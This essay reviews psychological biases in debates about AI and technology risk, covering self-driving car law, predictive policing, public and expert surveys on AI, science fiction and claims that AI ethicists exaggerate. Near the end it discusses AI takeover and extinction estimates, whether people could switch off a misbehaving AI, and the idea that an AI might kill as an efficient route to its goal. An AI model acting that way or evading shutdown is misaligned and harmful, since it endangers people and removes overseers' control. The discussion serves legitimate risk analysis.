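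Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* deals with much of this problem by assigning responsibility in advance. Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. The entity must also be reputable and financially sound. *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a guide by the law firm CMS, explains that drivers are immune from prosecution for how the car drives while its self-driving feature is on. Insurers compensate other road users under an earlier law.

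The Act also makes individuals criminally liable. A company commits a crime if it gives the government false safety information or fails to provide safety information that the law requires. Senior managers who consent to this commit the same offence, which carries up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if the information would have revealed a higher risk of the kind of incident that then killed or seriously injured someone.

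However, these offences punish deception, not the crash. If an honest company's car kills a pedestrian, the government may suspend the car's authorisation and an insurer may pay the family, but perhaps nobody will go to prison. Some of the gap therefore remains, but it is smaller than it looks, because courts don't punish careful human drivers for unavoidable accidents either.

Most of the system is not yet running, and the government has delayed full operation of the Act from 2026 to late 2027. It cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act until both Houses of Parliament approve a statement of safety principles. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that ministers opened a consultation on a draft in June 2026, with a deadline of 9 September. A permit scheme for self-driving taxis and buses took effect on 15 May 2026, and a week later the government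 invited operators to apply for a pilot on ordinary roads.

The pilot is partly meant to gather evidence, so other road users will again be part of a trial without having individually consented. But permits for passenger services require the consent of the relevant local authorities, and ministers must consult groups representing road users about the safety principles. This collective consent is close to the democratic control that Laakasuo et al. recommend.

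The Act also shows that democratic control can include counting lives. Its safety principles must aim for self-driving cars that are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads that are safer overall than they would be without such cars. Parliament therefore wrote both a minimum standard and a comparison of consequences into law.

### Predicting where crime will happen

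Laakasuo and colleagues argue that safety, too, can push other values aside. They begin with the film *Minority Report* (2002), in which the police jail people for crimes they haven't yet committed. Their real example is software, used by some American police forces, that forecasts which neighbourhoods will have the most crime. They say it can create a feedback loop in which police find cannabis in people's pockets where they search, and the arrests then justify more searches there.

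Suppose two districts, North and South, have equal numbers of people carrying cannabis, and each patrol makes two arrests a month. The police start with 60 patrols in North and 40 in South, and each month they move 10 patrols to the district with more arrests.

| | Patrols in North | Patrols in South | Arrests in North | Arrests in South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 60 | 40 | 120 | 80 |
| Month 2 | 70 | 30 | 140 | 60 |
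| Month 3 | 80 | 20 | 160 | 40 |

By the third month, North appears to have four times as much crime as South, though nothing about the residents has changed. Whether the gap grows depends on how the police use the figures. If they divided patrols in proportion to arrests, the split would stay at 60 to 40, which would still be unfair to North but wouldn't get worse. If they compared arrests per patrol, they would find two per patrol in each district and have no reason to patrol one more than the other.

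The risk of a feedback loop also depends on the type of crime. People don't report their own drug possession, so drug records depend almost entirely on where officers look. Burglary records depend less on patrols because victims call the police. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a forecasting algorithm on drug records from Oakland, California. It would have sent officers mainly to areas where the police had already recorded many drug offences, although survey data suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly. A randomised trial in Los Angeles, which forecast burglaries and car thefts, found no significant change in the ethnic mix of those arrested. Two of its three authors had co-founded the company that sold the software. These results suggest that the loop is a serious danger for drug offences, but not that every crime forecast produces one.

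Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned a practice closer to the one in the film: using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. Because of the word "solely", the ban doesn't cover systems that combine a profile with other evidence, which the Act classes as high-risk. It also doesn't generally cover forecasts about places, so the feedback loop in Laakasuo and colleagues' cannabis example could continue.

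### Drug users and tax evaders

Laakasuo et al. use the us-and-them bias to explain why the police aim such tools at drug users rather than at financial criminals, who they say do society more damage. This bias is the tendency to value one's own group more and to accept harsher measures against others. In their account, policymakers think of drug users as poor outsiders, although doctors, lawyers and professors use illegal drugs too, and find it easier to identify with people who commit financial crimes.

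Their main example of the contrast is an algorithm for finding tax evaders in an EU country. They write that it was ready to pick out thousands of names for investigation when the Eurogroup (the eurozone's finance ministers) and the "troika" of international lenders obstructed it. They doubt that European officials would have objected to a similar search for drug users. Their only sources are two books by Yanis Varoufakis, who was in a dispute with those same institutions as Greece's finance minister in 2015. He may be right, but his account is weak evidence of his opponents' motives.

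The bias doesn't clearly explain his story, either. To a German or Dutch finance minister, Greek tax evaders are foreigners, so the bias should have made the Eurogroup harsher towards them. It would explain leniency only if wealth mattered more than nationality, and Laakasuo and colleagues don't say how to tell in advance which group will count as "us". Governments also do use such tools against financial crime. For more than a decade, Britain's tax authority has used software to look for evaders, and many countries require banks to watch for suspicious payments.

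The cost of investigations could explain much of the difference. An officer can find cannabis in a few minutes, whereas a fraud case may occupy accountants and lawyers for years. A police chief who has to show results would therefore favour drug arrests even while valuing every citizen equally. Political power could explain more of the difference, again without anyone despising the poor, because wealthy suspects can hire lawyers and lobby ministers.

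To show that bias has an effect of its own, researchers would have to hold the offence and the cost constant and change only the offender's group. Light, Massoglia and King (2014), which Laakasuo et al. cite, came fairly close when they found that American federal courts sentenced non-citizens more harshly than citizens for comparable offences. This supports a bias in punishment, but it doesn't show that bias decides where governments use algorithms. Cost and power are enough to explain the contrast between drugs and fraud, though bias may well make it worse.

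### Do rights follow from psychology?

As a remedy, Laakasuo and colleagues call for respect for human dignity, rights and responsibilities, and for democratic agreements that govern how technology develops. They consider safety one value among several, and want the rule of law to protect an individual's "absolute value", which nobody may convert into money or utility.

None of this follows from the psychology alone. Experiments can show that people judge outsiders more harshly, but calling that an error assumes that outsiders deserve equal treatment. Someone who already believes this can use the psychology to choose safeguards. For example, if majorities tend to favour themselves, they may vote for surveillance they expect to fall on others. That is a reason to have courts and constitutional rights that bind majorities, and to be cautious about the democratic half of the remedy.

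A consequentialist could support the same safeguards because unchecked surveillance does so much harm. Laakasuo et al. sometimes argue this way. They warn that very efficient law enforcement could suppress useful activity on the edge of the law, and give the example of two drug-assisted treatments for mental illness that American regulators have singled out as promising. They credit activists from marginalised groups with helping to make these treatments possible. A rough count of crimes prevented would miss such benefits of restraint.

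The idea of absolute value is hard to apply to roads. Every speed limit above walking pace trades some lives for convenience, and British officials assign a sum of money to each death prevented when they decide which road improvements to fund. If absolute value ruled out all such trades, it would rule out ordinary traffic as well as self-driving cars. Laakasuo and colleagues presumably mean something narrower, such as that nobody should bear a serious risk merely for another person's profit. Many people would accept that principle as a moral view about fairness, but the trolley experiments can't show whether it is true.

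## High hopes, science fiction and the dispute over exaggerated risk

Whether it is fair to expose people to a risk depends partly on how large the risk is and what they stand to gain. Laakasuo and colleagues think people overestimate what they will gain from AI and overlook the danger.

### Made for us, therefore good

Part of their explanation is the egocentric teleology bias, which they take from a 2018 book chapter by the psychologist Jesse Preston. People tend to feel that the world is arranged around them and to explain things by the purposes they seem to serve. Together, these tendencies make a large flat rock seem to exist for people to sit on, and whatever seems to exist for our benefit also seems good. Laakasuo et al. extend the idea to technology, arguing that people see themselves as complex, purposeful and good, and so assume that the complex, purposeful things they build are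 also good, or at least harmless.

Preston's chapter concerns belief in intelligent design in nature, and its argument applies differently to technology. It is a mistake to look for a purpose in a rock, which nobody designed, but a profiling algorithm has a designer and a purpose. People go wrong only if they assume that its purpose is to benefit them, when the police force or advertiser that ordered it may want something else. Laakasuo and colleagues cite no experiment on whether people make this mistake about AI. They also name nuclear power stations among the technologies that may strike people as neutral or good, an odd choice, since many people have feared them for decades.

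### Pascal's Wager

AI also raises higher hopes than most technologies. Laakasuo et al. mention personal tutors, nearly unlimited energy, world peace and an end to scarcity, and compare these hopes to the Christian promise of heaven. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that it is rational to bet on God, because even a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs any finite loss. Someone could similarly argue that any sacrifice is worth a chance of utopia through AI.

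The reasoning also works with a finite prize. A one-in-a-million chance of a prize worth a billion is worth 1,000 on average, so someone who goes only by averages will prefer it to a certain 100, despite a 99.9999% chance of winning nothing. Laakasuo and colleagues don't endorse such bets, and say that economists may rightly be unconvinced by them. They hypothesize that people are intuitively credulous about enormous rewards, however unlikely.

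The same arithmetic can support fear. If the project also carries a two-in-a-million chance of losing a billion, it is worth −1,000 on average, and the certain 100 is better. Nobody can estimate the effects of AI precisely enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million chance from a two-in-a-million chance, so we can't use the calculation to decide whether to take the risk.

Laakasuo and colleagues make a better argument against long shots with the example of students who leave university to found companies. If 1,000 students each have a 1% chance of success, about ten will succeed, and society may gain from those ten even though 990 fail. But a society that risks its own future on a 1% chance will probably lose, so a gamble that makes sense for many separate people can be reckless for all of them together.

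### Does what seems beneficial also seem safe?

Laakasuo et al. doubt that frightening stories about AI balance the hopeful ones, because of the affect heuristic. This is the tendency to judge risk and benefit from one overall feeling, so that what seems beneficial also seems safe. In an experiment they cite, Melissa Finucane and colleagues (2000) gave people information about either the risks or the benefits of technologies such as nuclear power. People who read that the benefits were high tended to lower their risk estimates, although they had learned nothing new about the risks.

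Laakasuo and colleagues call this a mistake because larger benefits usually come with larger risks. That is often true of investments, but a new vaccine can be both more effective and safer than the old one. They also come close to an all-bad judgment themselves when they describe the technological developments changing the planet as "hostile to life" and perhaps "outright evil".

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026) provide a partial test in *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI*. They surveyed 589 Americans about 100 uses of AI, including romance with a robot and letting AI decide criminal sentences. Each participant saw 12 of these and ticked whichever of five descriptions applied: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability. Participants then rated how acceptable each use was, from 1 to 7. The five qualities together predicted 91.4%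 of the variation in acceptability between uses.

Eriksson and colleagues describe the five qualities as "relatively independent", and all of them improved the prediction. If people had judged each use from a single feeling, one quality should have predicted acceptability almost as well as all five.

This counts against a strong version of the affect heuristic, but a weaker version could still be true. The researchers averaged the answers for each use. If half the participants ticked only "beneficial" and the other half ticked only "risky", each person would have judged as the heuristic predicts, yet the averages would show moderate benefit and moderate risk. Participants could also tick "beneficial to someone" while thinking of a company's profits, without liking the product any more.

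*How do people feel about AI* (2025), a British survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, asked separately about benefits and concerns for each use of AI, and reports that people can see both at once. This is hard to reconcile with Laakasuo and colleagues' statement that people tend to view technologies as "either all-good or all-bad".

### Is the public too hopeful?

Recent American polls show more wariness than enthusiasm about AI. In October 2026, AP-NORC reported that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. In November, Our World in Data compared five surveys and found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI in every one.

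Laakasuo and colleagues could accept these figures. They grant that people may be cautious about most uses of AI, but suggest that high hopes for one use could still make people careless about AI in general. The polls also came five years after the article, when chatbots had become familiar.

More fundamentally, a poll can't show whether people are too hopeful unless we know how dangerous AI is. Someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% may be more pessimistic than most people, but is still too optimistic if the real chance is 5%. The polls refute the idea that Americans are mostly enthusiastic, but not the idea that they underestimate the risk.

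According to GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, people in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in the United States and Britain. A bias shared by all humans can't explain that difference by itself.

AI experts are more hopeful about AI than the public is. In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate short scenarios, such as AI creating many jobs or considering humans a threat. Each person rated 15 of the 71 scenarios for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. The experts thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did.

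The two groups also weighed risk differently. In their overall judgements, the public gave risk half as much weight as benefit, and the experts gave it a third as much. If everybody rated a scenario 2 for benefit and 5 for risk on a simplified scale, the public's verdict would be slightly negative (2 − 5/2 = −0.5) and the experts' slightly positive (2 − 5/3 ≈ 0.3). More education about AI might not remove that disagreement, because it concerns how much a risk should matter. The survey can't show which group is biased. Experts know more about AI, but many also have careers that depend on it.

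If people believe what they wish, they should also rate the scenarios they want as more likely. PsyPost's *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* describes a survey that found little or no correlation between how likely people thought a scenario was and how beneficial or risky it seemed. Participants expected criminals to misuse AI, for example, but didn't expect it to improve relationships. Wishful thinking could still have raised some estimates from very low to low, but it did not make desirable scenarios seem more likely than the others.

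### Science fiction

Many people blame films for the fear of AI. Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024), in *Are the robots taking over?*, write that stories like *I, Robot* have fuelled "mass hysteria", and list 17 films to show that cinema mostly presents AI as a threat. Their list includes *Short Circuit* and *Bicentennial Man*, in which the robots are the heroes.

Laakasuo and colleagues claim that science fiction fans view robots more favourably than other people do, whether the stories are hopeful like *Star Trek* or dark like *The Terminator*. They offer this as a sign that exciting possibilities lower people's guard. This is nearly the opposite of the complaint above, though readers could easily confuse the two because the paper ends by contrasting the future in *Star Trek* with those in *Blade Runner* and *The Matrix*.

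Their support for the claim is thin. They cite four studies, all by teams that included Laakasuo. Judging by the titles, only one concerns robots: an experiment on the moral psychology of sex robots, led by Mika Koverola. Two deal with mind uploading (copying a person's mind into a computer) and one with enhancing the brain. In the 2018 study of mind uploading, people who knew more science fiction were more likely to approve of the technology, but someone can approve of uploading and still distrust robots.

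Laakasuo et al. also don't describe any comparison between fans of hopeful stories and fans of dark ones, which they would need to support the claim that tone makes no difference. Because many fans enjoy both, researchers would have to measure how much of each kind people read or watch. Even then, a correlation wouldn't show that the stories changed anyone's mind, because people who already like robots may be drawn to science fiction.

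A film could still frighten its audience for a while. In *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025), Davies and Roy-Stang suggest that people may judge AI more dangerous just after watching a film about killer robots destroying the world, and that a cheerful film may have the opposite effect. This is compatible with what Laakasuo and colleagues say about fans, since a lifelong science fiction fan may like robots and still feel warier of them just after watching *The Terminator*.

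### Do ethicists exaggerate?

Bracanović (2026), a philosopher in Zagreb, starts from similar evolutionary premises in *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* but reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that AI ethicists treat too many developments as pressing moral problems. He doesn't cite the 2021 article, but he draws on some of the same research, including Jonathan Haidt's work on moral intuition.

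He blames three evolved habits. People detect agents where there are none, treat situations that merely stir their feelings as moral problems, and are especially quick to pass on news of threats and wrongdoing. He thinks academic life makes this worse because an ethicist who finds nothing wrong with a technology has little to publish. Training also gives little protection. In a 2012 experiment by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, the order in which professional philosophers read familiar moral cases changed their judgements, just as it did for other people.

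Bracanović concedes that his case is "necessarily indirect and circumstantial" and that no study has tested whether AI ethicists are prone to over-detecting agents. His figures are mostly counts of publications and search results. For example, he finds about 59 publications a year on the ethics of self-driving cars since 2010, compared with about 25 a year on cloning since 1997. He is right to advise caution about such comparisons, because they can't show exaggeration unless we know how much attention each subject deserved. Self-driving cars unsurprisingly attract more work, since they already carry passengers on public roads while human cloning has remained hypothetical.

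He also points out that the disasters predicted in a 2023 open letter, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, have not happened. Three years without a disaster is weak evidence against a small risk. If the chance of disaster were 1% a year, the chance of three years without one would still be 97% (0.99³).

Both articles compare AI to religion. Laakasuo and colleagues use the promise of heaven to help explain excessive hope. Bracanović mentions the promise of digital immortality too, but he also compares predictions of an AI takeover to prophecies of the apocalypse to help explain excessive fear.

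### Can a bias refute a claim about risk?

The two diagnoses don't strictly contradict each other, since the public could be too hopeful while ethicists are too worried. But they show how easily either side of an argument about AI can accuse the other of bias. Davies and Roy-Stang, who review about twenty biases that might affect judgements about AI, describe several that could push people in either direction:

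| Bias | How it could exaggerate the danger | How it could hide the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Availability: relying on what comes easily to mind | A film about killer robots is fresh in the memory | Nobody can remember a human extinction |
| Illusory truth: believing what one hears repeatedly | Headlines keep predicting doom | Companies keep advertising that their products are safe |
| Clustering: seeing patterns in chance events | A few unrelated accidents look like a trend | A lucky run looks like proof of safety |
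| Bandwagon: adopting popular beliefs | One's friends are alarmed | One's friends are relaxed |

A belief may be true even when a bias clearly explains why somebody holds it. A person who distrusts a bridge because of a nightmare has a bad reason, but the bridge may still be cracked. Evidence of bias does affect how much weight we should give that person's opinion.

Suppose 10 of 100 new AI systems are dangerous. A careful ethicist warns about 9 of the dangerous systems and 18 of the harmless ones, so a third of the warnings (9 out of 27) are correct. An alarmist warns about all 100, and 10% of those warnings are correct. Anyone who discovers that a trusted ethicist is an alarmist should lower their estimate of the danger from 33% to the 10% they would have assumed without a warning, but not to zero. Likewise, if an engineer calls every system safe, 10% of those systems are still dangerous.

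An accusation of bias weakens a belief most when nothing else supports it. If our only reason to think a robot suffers is that it looks hurt, then showing that its looks mislead us leaves us no reason to think so. Many claims about AI risk also rest on arguments and tests, which a critic has to answer directly.

Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain do offer some direct evidence. They cite superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), who put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 0.38%, and AI experts, who put it at 3%. They conclude that the threat is low and ask what else could be driving the fear. But a 3% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 240 million deaths on average, and even a 0.38% chance amounts to about 30 million. A person could accept the lower estimate and be very worried without being hysterical or ignorant.

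The psychologist Steven Pinker combines both kinds of argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He thinks it is a fallacy to assume that an AI would have motives harmful to humans. He adds that people clever enough to build a powerful AI wouldn't give it obviously destructive goals, and that they could turn it off if it misbehaved. Laakasuo and colleagues agree with him in a footnote, but only to the extent that institutions are willing and able to prevent conflict and social harm.

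That condition greatly weakens Pinker's reassurance, because much of the dispute is about whether institutions would act in time. A company might hesitate to switch off a profitable system, or might not notice the problem until hospitals and banks depended on it. Pinker may be right that people imagine AI as malicious, but Laakasuo et al. reject the idea that harm requires a harmful motive. They point out in their main text that killing can be an efficient way for an AI to reach its goal even if it does not desire anyone's death.

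### Checking a judgement

Knowing about a bias is a good reason to check one's judgement, though it can't settle how large a risk is. Laakasuo and colleagues hope that awareness of intuitive thinking will improve the debate. The experiments that Davies and Roy-Stang review suggest that awareness helps with some biases but not others. Giving operations managers definitions and examples reduced several of their errors in judging probability. But people who know about anchoring (relying too heavily on the first number they hear) remain prone to it. Making them list reasons why that number might be irrelevant helps more. Training also reduced people's overconfidence, but they were still far too sure of themselves.

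Other remedies change how people work together. In one experiment, 58% of participants judged a combination of two things more likely than one of them alone, although a combination can never be more likely than either of its parts. Someone makes this error if they think human-level AI is more likely to be built by a particular company than to be built at all. The error rate fell to 33% when participants had a small incentive to answer correctly, and to about 17% when they could consult two other people. People who consult each other may simply copy each other's answers, so Davies and Roy-Stang recommend that they form and record their own views first.

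They also recommend writing down predictions and the reasons for them, because people who know an outcome tend to believe they had expected it. For decisions that affect very different numbers of people, they suggest calculating the effects instead of trusting feelings. In one study, participants would pay about $80 to save 2,000 birds and only $88 to save 200,000.

Most of these remedies have the advantage that nobody must first decide whether optimists or pessimists are biased. An ethicist who lists reasons why a system might be harmless and an engineer who lists ways it could fail use the same method. However, most of the experiments had nothing to do with AI, and Davies and Roy-Stang call for trials inside the companies and government agencies that make decisions about it. They found no remedy for framing effects, in which people choose differently depending on whether they read about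 lives saved or lives lost.
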